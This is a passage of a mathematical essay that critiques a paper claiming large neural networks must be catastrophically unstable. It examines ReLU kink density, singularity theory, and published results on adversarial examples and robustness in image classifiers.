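$$r(x) = 1{,}000\,\sigma(x - 0.5) - 1{,}000\,\sigma(x - 0.501)$$

The output is 0 up to $x = 0.5$, rises to 1 at $x = 0.501$, and then stays there. The ramp has two kinks and a slope of 1,000. The function is steep only between the kinks, inside a linear region.

| Function on the interval from 0 to 1 | Linear pieces | Largest slope | Label flips |
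|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tents, $T(x)$ | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| $T(x)/1{,}024$, with the cut-off at 1/2,048 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
| $g(x) = x + T(x)/2{,}048$ | 1,024 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Ramp, $r(x)$ | 3 | 1,000 | 1 |

Being near a kink is therefore not evidence of instability by itself. Hanin and Rolnick suggested a link between kinks and adversarial examples, but it concerns inputs that are far from a kink. Two inputs closer together than the typical distance to a kink probably lie in the same linear region, and Hanin and Rolnick considered such inputs unlikely to receive different labels. They therefore proposed the distance to the nearest kink as a rough lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example. When kinks crowd together, this bound shrinks, which removes a reason for confidence but does not bring an adversarial example any closer.

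### Yao's formulas

Yao turns the argument into numbers with a lower bound on the catastrophe density $\rho$, effectively the share of inputs within $\delta$ of a kink. For $N$ units, $d$ inputs and a region of radius $R$, the bound is

$$\rho(\delta) \ge 1 - \exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{d} \binom{N}{k} c_k \left(\frac{\delta}{R}\right)^{d-k+1}\right),$$

where the term for each $k$ concerns the places where $k$ boundaries cross. This cannot hold for every network with $N$ units, because setting all the weights to zero leaves a network with no kinks. At best it could describe a typical network.

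Yao's worked example has 100 units, two inputs, $\delta = 0.01$ and $R = 1$. With these values, the sum in the theorem is $0.01c_1 + 49.5c_2$, but the example uses $c_1 + 0.495c_2$, which swaps the powers of $\delta/R$. The example's version fits the geometry better, since the area within $\delta$ of a line is proportional to $\delta$ and the area within $\delta$ of a crossing point is proportional to $\delta^2$. But its second term counts some area twice, because any point near a crossing is already near a line. Yao reports a density of about 0.43 without giving a value for $c_1$ or $c_2$. If both were 1, the example's formula would give 0.78, and the theorem's would give practically 1.

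If 100 random lines cross a disc of radius 1, each has a 1 per cent chance of passing within 0.01 of a given point away from the edge. The share of points near at least one line is then about $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent. Yao's figure of 0.43 is therefore not unreasonably high as an estimate of how much of the disc lies near a kink, but it is a mistake to describe all of that area as "catastrophically unstable".

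For large networks Yao gives a second bound, in which $C$ is the network's complexity and $\Gamma(d+1)$ equals $d!$:

$$\rho(\delta, C) \ge 1 - \exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{C}{\delta^{d-1}}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln 2}{\Gamma(d+1)}$$

Here $\delta$ is in the denominator, so with two or more inputs the bound approaches 1 as $\delta$ shrinks. It should approach 0, because fewer points lie within a smaller distance of a kink. Hanin and Rolnick expect the volume within a given distance of the kinks to be roughly proportional to that distance. An earlier theorem in Yao's paper has the same fault, with $\delta^d$ in place of $\delta^{d-1}$. Yao attributes the $\delta^d$ to the volume of a ball of radius $\delta$, but that volume shrinks with $\delta$, so it belongs in the numerator.

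A network that applies one tent to the first of two inputs and ignores the second shows the size of the error. It has three units and three kink lines, and its inputs fill a square with sides of length 1:

| Distance $\delta$ | True share within $\delta$ of a kink | Yao's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 99.997% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 100%, less about one part in $10^{45}$ |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 100%, less about one part in $10^{451}$ |

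Yao states the bound for $C$ tending to infinity, but also uses the formula to calculate the largest safe complexity, $C_0$, which is far below one unit, so testing the formula on three units seems fair. With two inputs, $\delta = 0.001$ and at most 1 per cent of inputs near a catastrophe, $C_0$ is about 0.00003. A network that outputs the same constant for every input has a single adjustable number, so its $C$ is 1, more than 30,000 times this limit. The formula implies that practically all of this network's inputs are catastrophic, even though its output never changes.

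By the same standard, the random-line calculation gives a more sensible limit of about ten units. This is still far too few for a useful network, so correcting the mathematics would not overturn Yao's view that useful networks have kinks almost everywhere. But the trade-off would still depend on treating those kinks as catastrophes.

Yao applies the two-input value of $C_0$ to GPT-4 and ResNet-152, neither of which has two inputs. The paper assigns about $10^{12}$ parameters to GPT-4, a language model, and about $10^8$ to ResNet-152, an image classifier. The resulting densities are also inconsistent with the formula. They are $1 - 10^{-10^6}$ for GPT-4 and $1 - 10^{-10^4}$ for ResNet-152, so the exponents $10^6$ and $10^4$ differ by a factor of 100. The formula makes these exponents proportional to $C$, so with the same $d$ and $\delta$ they would differ by a factor of 10,000.

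The formula for depth is

$$\rho_{\text{deep}} = \rho_{\text{single}}^{\,L} + \text{interaction terms},$$

which Yao presents as showing that catastrophes amplify from layer to layer. A density lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. With Yao's own figure of 0.43 for one layer, the leading term for ten layers is about 0.0002. Any amplification would have to come from the interaction terms, and Yao does not define them.

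### Kinks near the data

A better argument is that a function with a bounded output needs many kinks to be steep in many places. Suppose the inputs and outputs both lie between 0 and 1, and the function has $k$ kinks. It then has at most $k+1$ straight pieces, and the output changes by at most 1 on each, so these changes add up to at most $k+1$. The slope can therefore exceed $s$ on at most a share $(k+1)/s$ of inputs. With nine kinks, the slope can exceed 1,000 on at most 1 per cent of inputs, but with thousands of kinks it could do so almost everywhere.

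Experiments provide evidence that kinks near the data matter in practice. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) kept training networks long after they had fitted their training data, and attacked them throughout with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every pixel of an image in the direction that increases the network's error, within a fixed limit. To estimate the density of kinks, they placed a small frame of points around an input and counted the units that switched on or off within it.

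Kink density around the data usually fell at the start of training, rose until the network fitted its training set, and then fell again. During this last phase, kinks moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary. On MNIST, the density also fell around randomly chosen inputs. The networks became robust to the attack only after the final fall had begun. One image classifier started to resist attacks after about 10,000 training steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary test images. Humayun and colleagues saw a similar delay in several other image classifiers and in a small language model whose text embeddings they perturbed.

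These results support a link between instability and kinks near the data, but not between instability and network size. The number of units stayed constant while the kinks moved. In all four comparisons where Humayun and colleagues varied width or depth, the larger network became robust earlier in training. In one comparison, they widened an MNIST classifier from 20 units to 2,000.

However, adding batch normalisation prevented or greatly delayed the late gain in robustness. Humayun and colleagues do not know why kinks migrate so late. Their attack uses the function's slope to search for adversarial examples, so it can fail where the network is nearly flat even if such examples exist.

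Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, developed a theory to help explain these findings. They add small random noise to the units' thresholds, calculate the expected density of kinks at each input, and average it over the data. They call the result local complexity, $\mathrm{LC}$. They compare it with total variation, $\mathrm{TV}$, which is the average steepness of the network over the same data. Their theorem, rearranged, is

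$$\mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \frac{\max_\ell C_\ell}{c\,L}\,\big(\mathrm{LC} + \text{correction terms}\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $c$ depends on the noise, and $C_\ell$ is the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network after layer $\ell$.

A steep unit crosses its randomly shifted threshold at more places than a flat one does, so the density of kinks near an input reflects how steep the units are there. The later layers can multiply the steepness of an earlier layer by at most $C_\ell$. If there are few kinks near the data and the later layers do not amplify much, the whole network must be fairly flat there on average.

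Patel and Montúfar trained a network with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images. Late in training, local complexity and total variation fell together while robustness rose. They warn that the theorem may not fully explain this, because the Lipschitz constants also change during training and the two measures do not always move together. Networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights typically had lower local complexity, so the trainer can partly control the density of kinks near the data.

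Low average steepness reliably rules out adversarial examples only in a simple case. Patel and Montúfar proved that, for a network with one input, low enough total variation rules them out around a point that the network classifies with a clear margin. To change the label, the output would have to move from its current value to the cut-off, which would raise the average steepness. With many inputs, a narrow spike can move the output to the cut-off while adding almost nothing to the average.

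The inequality also gives only an upper limit on steepness, so a function with high local complexity need not be steep. Dividing the ten tents' output by 1,024 lowers the total variation by the same factor and leaves the local complexity unchanged. The function $g$ has nearly as many kinks near its inputs as that network, yet its total variation is that of a straight line. Yao needs the opposite inequality, in which a high density of kinks guarantees at least a certain amount of instability. These functions are counterexamples to it as a general rule.

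A defender could reply that these examples are contrived and that kinks and steepness still grow together in typical networks. For very wide random networks, this is not so. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved that when all the biases are zero, the Lipschitz constant is very likely to be within a constant factor of

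$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $L$ the number of hidden layers. The width does not appear. With random biases, and under mild conditions on their distribution, their upper bound is proportional to $\sqrt{d}\,(\sqrt{L} + \sqrt{\ln N})$ for layers of width $N$. Widening every layer from 1,000 units to a million raises this bound by less than half. By Hanin and Rolnick's count, the same change would create about a thousand times as many kinks along a line.

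These networks are untrained, and the zero-bias result requires them to be far wider than they are deep. Training can make a network much steeper, as it did for the image classifier of Raghu and colleagues, so the theorem does not show that large trained networks are stable. But even in typical random networks, a thousandfold increase in kinks need not make the network anywhere near a thousand times steeper. Kinks do make formal verification slower, but having too few can force a network to be unstable when it has to fit noisy data.

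## The argument from singularity theory

Yao argues that almost every smooth function has dense singularities, and that large networks with smooth activation functions inherit them from the functions they can approximate. Specifically, Yao claims that for any small $\varepsilon$, a large enough network with randomly chosen weights has, with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$, a catastrophe density of at least $1-\varepsilon$.

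The premise about smooth functions is the reverse of the theorem Yao cites to support it, and the conclusion would not follow even if the premise were true.

### What Morse and Whitney proved

For a smooth function with one output, the singular points are its critical points, where the slope is zero in every direction, such as peaks, valley bottoms and saddle points. A critical point is non-degenerate if the matrix of second derivatives there, $H$, is invertible. At zero, $x^2$ has a non-degenerate critical point and $x^3$ has a degenerate one. A Morse function, named after Marston Morse, is a smooth function whose critical points are all non-degenerate. Morse proved that every smooth function has a Morse function arbitrarily close to it. Small changes to a function can eliminate its degenerate critical points. In an example from *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023), adding $ax$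 to $x^3$ removes the critical point if $a$ is positive and splits it into two non-degenerate ones if $a$ is negative, however close $a$ is to zero.

Non-degenerate critical points are isolated, so each critical point of a Morse function has a ball around it that contains no others. Near such a point $p$, the gradient is approximately $H(x-p)$, where $H$ is the Hessian at $p$. Since $H$ is invertible, this is zero only at $p$.

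Yao names Whitney's theorem but cites no paper for it. The relevant paper is Whitney (1955), *On singularities of mappings of Euclidean spaces*, which concerns smooth maps from the plane to the plane. A point is singular if the map's derivative there, a two-by-two matrix, has determinant zero. Whitney proved that any such map can be approximated arbitrarily closely by a smooth map whose only singular points are folds and cusps. Folds lie along smooth curves, like the crease in a folded sheet of paper, and cusps are isolated points on those curves.

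The map $F(x,y) = (x^3 + xy,\; y)$ has both. Its derivative is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3x^2 + y & x \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant $3x^2 + y$, so the singular set is the parabola $y = -3x^2$. The origin is a cusp and every other point on the parabola is a fold. The example is representative, because Whitney showed that near any cusp of a sufficiently smooth map, a suitable choice of coordinates gives the map this formula, up to signs.

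A parabola has zero area. It is also nowhere dense, because the determinant is non-zero at any point off the parabola and, by continuity, throughout some small disc around that point. In the square where $x$ and $y$ run from −1 to 1, about 1.2 per cent of points lie within 0.01 of the parabola, and about 0.12 per cent lie within 0.001.

Real networks have many more inputs and outputs. Ruas (2022), in *Old and new results on density of stable mappings*, recounts that Whitney expected smooth maps in every dimension to also be close to ones whose singularities keep their form under small changes. In 1959 René Thom found a counterexample with nine inputs and nine outputs. Singularities become much more complicated in high dimensions, but they still occupy no volume. A theorem that Hunt, Sauer and Yorke prove in *Prevalence* implies that the singular set of a typical smooth map with $n$ inputs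 and $p$ outputs, where $p$ is at most $n$, has dimension at most $p-1$. This gives isolated points for one output and curves for maps of the plane. For an image classifier with a million pixels and 1,000 scores, the singular set has dimension at most 999 in a million-dimensional space.

For functions with one output, there is a quicker way to see that the premise is wrong. If the critical points of a smooth function are dense, its gradient is zero on a dense set. Because the gradient is continuous, it is then zero everywhere, so the function is constant.

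### Critical points and sensitivity

A function is least sensitive at its critical points. If $p$ is a critical point and $h$ a small move, then

$$f(p+h) \approx f(p) + \tfrac12\, h^{\mathsf T} H h,$$

so the effect of the move shrinks with the square of its length. For $x^2$, a move of 0.01 changes the output by 0.0001 at $x = 0$ and by about 0.02 at $x = 1$. When there are several outputs, a singular point can still be steep in some directions, but if there are at least as many inputs as outputs, there is an additional direction in which the outputs barely respond. In the map $F$, increasing $x$ by 0.01 changes the first output by only 0.00015 at the point (0.5, −0.75), which is on the parabola. At (0.5, 0.75), which is not, the same move changes it by 0.015.

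A universal approximator must be able to have critical points, because it has to imitate functions with peaks. In *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025) describe how this depends on layer widths for networks with one output, full-rank weight matrices and smooth activation functions that always rise or always fall. If no layer is wider than the one before it, the network has no critical points, whatever its weights, so the architecture is not a universal approximator. If the layers first widen and then narrow, critical points become possible. But *Analysis of the Geometric Structure of Neural Networks and Neural ODEs* (2024) proves that such a network is a Morse function for all weights except a set of zero volume. Its critical points are therefore isolated with probability 1 if the weights are drawn from any distribution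 with a density, such as a Gaussian.

Networks with a bottleneck (a layer narrower than some layer before it and some layer after it) can have degenerate critical points. But these points can't be dense in any region unless the network is constant there.

A function can still have a large number of isolated critical points. Di Lillo (2025), in *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks*, calculated how many to expect in networks with random weights and infinitely wide layers, for inputs on a $d$-dimensional sphere. With a smooth enough activation function, the expected number is finite at every depth. How it changes with the number of layers $L$ depends on a constant $r$, which is determined by the activation function and the variance of the biases:

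| Value of $r$ | Expected number of critical points as $L$ grows |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | approaches a constant |
| Exactly 1 | grows in proportion to $L^{d/2}$ |
| Above 1 | grows in proportion to $r^{Ld/2}$ |

With $d = 2$ and $r = 1.5$, adding 20 layers to an already deep network multiplies the number of critical points by about 3,300. Yao could fairly cite this case, because such networks also become steep. By the chain rule, the mean squared slope in any direction is $r^L$, so it grows by the same factor. But with $r$ below 1, extra layers make the function flatter. All of these networks have infinitely many units, so size alone does not give a smooth network even infinitely many critical points.

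ReLU is not smooth enough for Di Lillo's theorem. In simulations of very wide ReLU networks, Di Lillo counted more critical points each time the resolution increased, and conjectured that there may be infinitely many. Di Lillo also suggested that they may form a set of fractional dimension, which would still have zero volume.

### Thom's catastrophe theory

Yao's use of the word "catastrophe" recalls catastrophe theory, which Thom developed in the 1960s to explain how gradual causes can have sudden effects. Thom considered systems that settle at a minimum of an energy function while a control parameter slowly changes the function's shape. If the minimum a system occupies disappears, the system jumps to another.

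The standard example uses the same formula as the map $F$. Let the state of the system be $x$, let $u$ and $y$ be control parameters, and let the energy be

$$E(x) = \frac{x^4}{4} + \frac{y x^2}{2} - u x.$$

The slope of $E$ is zero where $x^3 + xy = u$, so finding the resting states for given $u$ and $y$ means inverting $F$. Suppose $y = -3$. For $u$ between −2 and 2 the energy has two minima, and we start the system in the left one. As $u$ rises, this minimum moves to the right and reaches $x = -1$ when $u = 2$. There it merges with the peak between the two minima and vanishes. The system then moves to the only remaining minimum, near $x = 2$, so a tiny increase in $u$ has moved the state by about 3. If $u$ then falls, the system stays on the right until $u = -2$, where it jumps from $x = 1$ to $x = -2$.

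Both jumps start from singular points of $F$, since the line $y = -3$ meets the parabola at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. But they occur only when something has to find $x$ from $u$. An ordinary feedforward network works in the other direction, computing its output from its input by a fixed formula. In that direction, $u$ is flat as a function of $x$ at exactly the points where the jumps start.

Thom's theory is more relevant when a system selects its output by finding a maximum or minimum. A classifier's label, for example, can switch when its two highest scores are nearly tied. The same can happen in a language model that always chooses the highest-scoring token, and because each chosen token becomes part of the next input, one switch can change the rest of the text. These jumps happen at ties between scores, even if the score functions have no singularities there.

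Recurrent networks, which feed their output back in as input, can have jumps much closer to the ones Thom studied. For example, suppose a network has a single unit that repeatedly replaces its state $h$ with $\tanh(2h + u)$, where $u$ is the input. When $u = 0$, it has two stable resting states, at about −0.96 and 0.96. If it starts in the negative one and $u$ rises slowly past 0.53, that state disappears and $h$ moves from about −0.71 to about 0.99. With a positive feedback weight of 1 or less instead of 2, there is only one resting state for each $u$, and no jump occurs. This instability depends on the strength of the feedback. A single unit can produce it, and even a network with a million units avoids it if its feedback is weak enough.

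### Typical continuous functions

Yao's premise becomes much more defensible if we replace smooth functions with continuous ones. The universal approximation theorem is about continuous functions, and Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz proved in 1931 that the typical continuous function has no derivative at any point. Such a function has no finite Lipschitz constant on any interval. This is close to what Yao describes, with extreme steepness everywhere and at every scale.

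But a network can approximate a function like this without copying all of its roughness. Let $T_k$ be the output of $k$ tents in a row. The function

$$B(x) = \frac{T_1(x)}{2} + \frac{T_2(x)}{4} + \frac{T_3(x)}{8} + \dots$$

is continuous but has no derivative anywhere between 0 and 1. If we keep only the first ten terms, a ReLU network can compute the sum exactly, and it differs from $B$ by at most 1/1,024. Each term has slope 1 or −1, so the network's Lipschitz constant is only 10. Twenty terms reduce the error to less than one in a million and raise the constant to 20.

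The saving applies only to details smaller than the permitted error. If the target function changes by $A$ between two nearby inputs, any approximation with error at most $\varepsilon$ must change by at least $A - 2\varepsilon$ between them. A target with large, rapid changes therefore needs steep approximations, and the typical continuous function may need far steeper ones than $B$ does.

Yao's claim that functions with dense catastrophes have "measure 1" also has a problem. Length is a natural measure on the line because shifting a set does not change its length. Hunt and colleagues explain why the usual function spaces have no useful equivalent. In an infinite-dimensional space, a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains infinitely many separate balls of radius $\varepsilon/4$. If shifting a set never changes its measure, all these smaller balls have the same measure. If that measure is positive,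 the larger ball has infinite measure, and if it is zero, the whole space has measure zero, because countably many such balls cover it. A claim about the probability of a function therefore has no meaning without a specified probability distribution.

The theorems of Whitney and Banach use a topological notion of "typical" instead. A property is generic if the set of functions that have it contains a countable intersection of open dense sets. A generic property can still have probability zero. Hunt and colleagues give the example of the Liouville numbers, which fractions approximate unusually well. They are generic among the real numbers, but the set of them has total length zero.

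Hunt and colleagues propose a notion closer to probability, called prevalence. Roughly, almost every function has a property if adding a random perturbation, drawn from one fixed distribution, to any function produces a function with that property with probability 1. In this sense, almost every smooth function on the line is a Morse function, while almost every continuous function is nowhere differentiable. Whether almost every function is Morse therefore depends on which space of functions we choose, and Yao chose the smooth ones.

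Yao's proof sketch does mention a measure on the network's weights, which is a reasonable choice. But under the usual random weights, the smooth networks without a bottleneck that Chemnitz and colleagues describe have only isolated critical points, if any, with probability 1. Networks need not inherit the typical behaviour of the functions they approximate, though Yao expects them to. Almost every real number is irrational, but no fraction is, even though fractions can approximate any real number. Likewise, every finite network with smooth activations is smooth, and every finite ReLU network is piecewise linear, however rough the functions they can approximate.

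Even if some networks in a family were catastrophic, training might select ones that aren't. Singularity theory can't establish that useful tasks require catastrophic functions. Yao's evidence that they do is the existence of adversarial examples.

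## The argument from adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are very common, but they are poor evidence about the tasks themselves. Yao infers from their presence in every kind of capable model that real tasks are unstable and that a good model has to copy this instability.

### What an adversarial example reveals about the task

An adversarial example is an error because the network's answer changes when the correct answer does not. If a faint change to a photograph of a truck makes a classifier answer "car", the photograph still shows a truck. The network is therefore unstable at a point where the correct answer is stable, so it has failed to learn the task correctly.

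Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often store only 256 brightness levels per pixel and discard finer differences, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than one level.

Some tasks do contain abrupt changes. One wrong digit in an account number sends a payment to a different person, and the word "not" can reverse the correct answer to a question. Let $f^*$ be the correct function, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two inputs at distance $\delta$ whose correct outputs differ by $\Delta$. If a function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ at both inputs, then

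$$\Delta \;\le\; |f^*(x)-f(x)| + |f(x)-f(x')| + |f(x')-f^*(x')| \;\le\; 2\varepsilon + L\delta,$$

and therefore

$$L \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta-2\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

Suppose a controller must switch a safety valve from closed (0) to open (1) between two pressure readings 0.01 apart, with an error of at most 0.1 at each reading. Its Lipschitz constant must be at least $(1-0.2)/0.01 = 80$. This bound does not depend on the number of units, so it applies equally to a network with two units, a network with a billion, and a formula written by hand. A small network can have a lower Lipschitz constant only if it exceeds the allowed error.

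This is a real trade-off between accuracy and smoothness, but the steepness that accuracy requires is correct behaviour. A task requires more steepness when inputs with different correct answers are closer together, and researchers can measure how close they are.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four image datasets. They took the distance between two images to be the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, and they compared the smallest of these distances with the size of change that researchers usually allow an attacker:

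| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger. In all four datasets, an attacker of the usual strength cannot move an image even halfway to the nearest image of another class.

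Yang and colleagues then proved that separation of this kind allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and give each class $i$ the score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i).$$

The classifier chooses the class with the lowest score. If an attacker moves an image by less than $r$, the image is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

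Each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$, about 9.4 for CIFAR-10. No such scores can have a smaller constant, because a class's score is 0 on its own images and at least 2 on all others, and the task-sensitivity bound for the closest pair is therefore $2/0.212$, also about 9.4. The bound would be half as large if the scores only had to go from 0 to 1. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) counts the pairs of training images that a given Lipschitz constant would make impossible to classify as required, and mentions 4 as a constant below which the training error could not reach zero.

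The theorem covers every image that could occur, but the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues reply that any closer pairs of images must be rare, because none appeared in the test sets. A more serious limitation is that the classifier measures distances to all possible truck photographs, and no dataset contains them all. Even if a robust function exists, training may not find it. The robust training methods that Yang and colleagues tested did much better on training images than on new ones.

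Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) later proved, in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, that a robust network may have to be impractically large even when the classes are well separated. A ReLU network with on the order of $Nd$ weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, can be correct and robust on a training set of $N$ well-separated examples with $d$ inputs each. But to be robust on new examples too, it may need a number of weights that grows exponentially with $d$. This holds even if a flat boundary separates the two classes and the attacker's changes are arbitrarily small. If the data lie on a surface of much lower dimension $k$, the required number of weights grows exponentially with $k$ rather than $d$.

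These are worst cases, and real photographs may be easier. But if real photographs are just as hard, networks fail because they have too little expressive power, the opposite of Yao's diagnosis. Li and colleagues conjecture that this lack of expressive power is why robust accuracy drops so much on new images.

### Why errors lie close to most inputs

A trained network can have errors close to almost every input, even when the classes are far apart. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to classify which sphere a point lies on, made no errors on 20 million test points. A search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly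 chosen points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The task is stable. A classifier can solve it by comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15. This distance has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and every input is 0.15 away from the boundary. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out that such a classifier is easy to construct, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds another robust one from the distances between points. Adversarial examples can therefore be close to most inputs even when the task is stable, so Yao's inference from the network to the task fails.

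Concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional space, explains this. On a unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, this is 0.018. Almost the whole surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction we choose as north.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of such a sphere. To keep the errors as far as possible from the other points, we should gather them in a cap around one pole. A normal distribution exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1 per cent of the time, so the cap begins at a height of

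$$\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.042.$$

A typical point is near the equator, so it is about 0.042 from the nearest error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. About 99 per cent of points lie within 0.084 of the cap of errors. If the same errors were arranged in any other way, they would be at least as close to typical points.

| Dimensions | Typical distance to an error, 1% error rate | Typical distance, one error in a million |
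|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 0.086 |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

The last row corresponds to a colour photograph with 224 pixels on each side. Distances run along the surface of the sphere.

These distances depend on the error rate and the dimension, not on expressive power. In the best case the errors form a cap, as they do when a linear rule cuts the sphere with a plane. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks on the spheres with three designs, from a single quadratic layer to an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters. For a given error rate, all three designs had errors at about the same distance, close to the theoretical best.

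The result gives some support to Yao's remark that "generalization gaps" cause failures. Learning from finite data usually leaves some errors, and in this geometry almost every point is close to an error, even when errors are very rare. Reducing the error rate increases this distance only slowly. To double it from 0.042, the error rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to less than two in a million.

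But the theorem imposes no limit on a classifier without errors, and the quadratic network reached a perfect solution when it had enough data. On spheres in 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network needed 2,000 units to be perfect, so one with 1,000 units needed more expressive power to eliminate its failures.

The bound also does not carry over directly to real images, which vary much more in some directions than in others. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1 per cent of images at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7 per cent, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average, so geometry alone did not force them to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

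### Theorems that apply to every classifier

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes theorems that assume a non-zero error rate from those that apply even to a perfect classifier. The second kind is closer to what Yao needs, because a perfect classifier can be unstable only if the task itself is unstable.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth function generates images from $d$ independent random numbers. If its Lipschitz constant is $L$ and no class contains more than half of the images, then at least

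$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

of all images lie within distance $\eta$ of an image that the classifier labels differently. For $\eta = 2L$, this is 83 per cent. With $L = 1$ and $d = 10{,}001$, a typical image has a length of about 100 after suitable scaling, and a change of length 2 is enough to alter most labels. The best any classifier can do is to be linear in the underlying random numbers.

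The theorem holds for the correct labels too, so under its assumptions most images would lie very close to an image that really belongs to another class, and Yao would be right about the task. But then small changes would fool people as well. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images do not come from a smooth generator with so many independent inputs.

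Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, make a different assumption. They consider images as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, and require that no image in a class be more than $U$ times as probable as it would be under a uniform distribution. If the classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube, then the share of that class's images that it either misclassifies or would misclassify after a move of length $\varepsilon$ is at least

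$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

With $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is 99.97 per cent. For comparison, a cube with 3,072 dimensions measures 55 from corner to corner. But $U = 1$ means the images are random static. If every pixel in a class stays within half of its range, and the images are otherwise random, $U$ is $2^{3072}$ and the formula guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 18. Real photographs are far more restricted. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) has the same limitation, because its bounds cover the space of all possible images, almost all of which are static.

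Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether high dimension itself makes networks vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to image size. Digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels were much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values, even after training on adversarial examples. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images. This is some evidence for Yao's view that complex tasks are harder to make robust, but it concerns the variety of the data, not the size of the network. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

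### Other proposed causes

If all capable models share a weakness, they may share a cause other than the task. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are too linear. Consider a linear score $w \cdot x$ with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. An attacker who may change each input by $\varepsilon$ can choose the direction of every change to match the sign of its weight, which raises the score by

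$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

With 3,072 inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the score rises by about $31m$. If all the weights have size $m$, random changes of the same size typically move it by only about $0.55m$, because their effects mostly cancel. A linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent misclassified 99 per cent of images after such an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that ReLU networks are vulnerable in much the same way because their designers made them nearly linear so that they would be easy to train.

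On this account, expressive power is part of the remedy. A linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training example while giving different examples different labels, but a sufficiently large network can, by the universal approximation theorem. Goodfellow and colleagues widened an MNIST network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and trained it on adversarial examples. Its error rate under attack was 17.9 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent for the same kind of network without this training. However, the attack took only one step, and Shafahi and colleagues report that stronger attacks soon defeated this defence. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2015) proves related limits for linear and quadratic classifiers. If the classes are hard for one of these kinds of classifier to distinguish, no classifier of that kind is robust,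 even if it is accurate.

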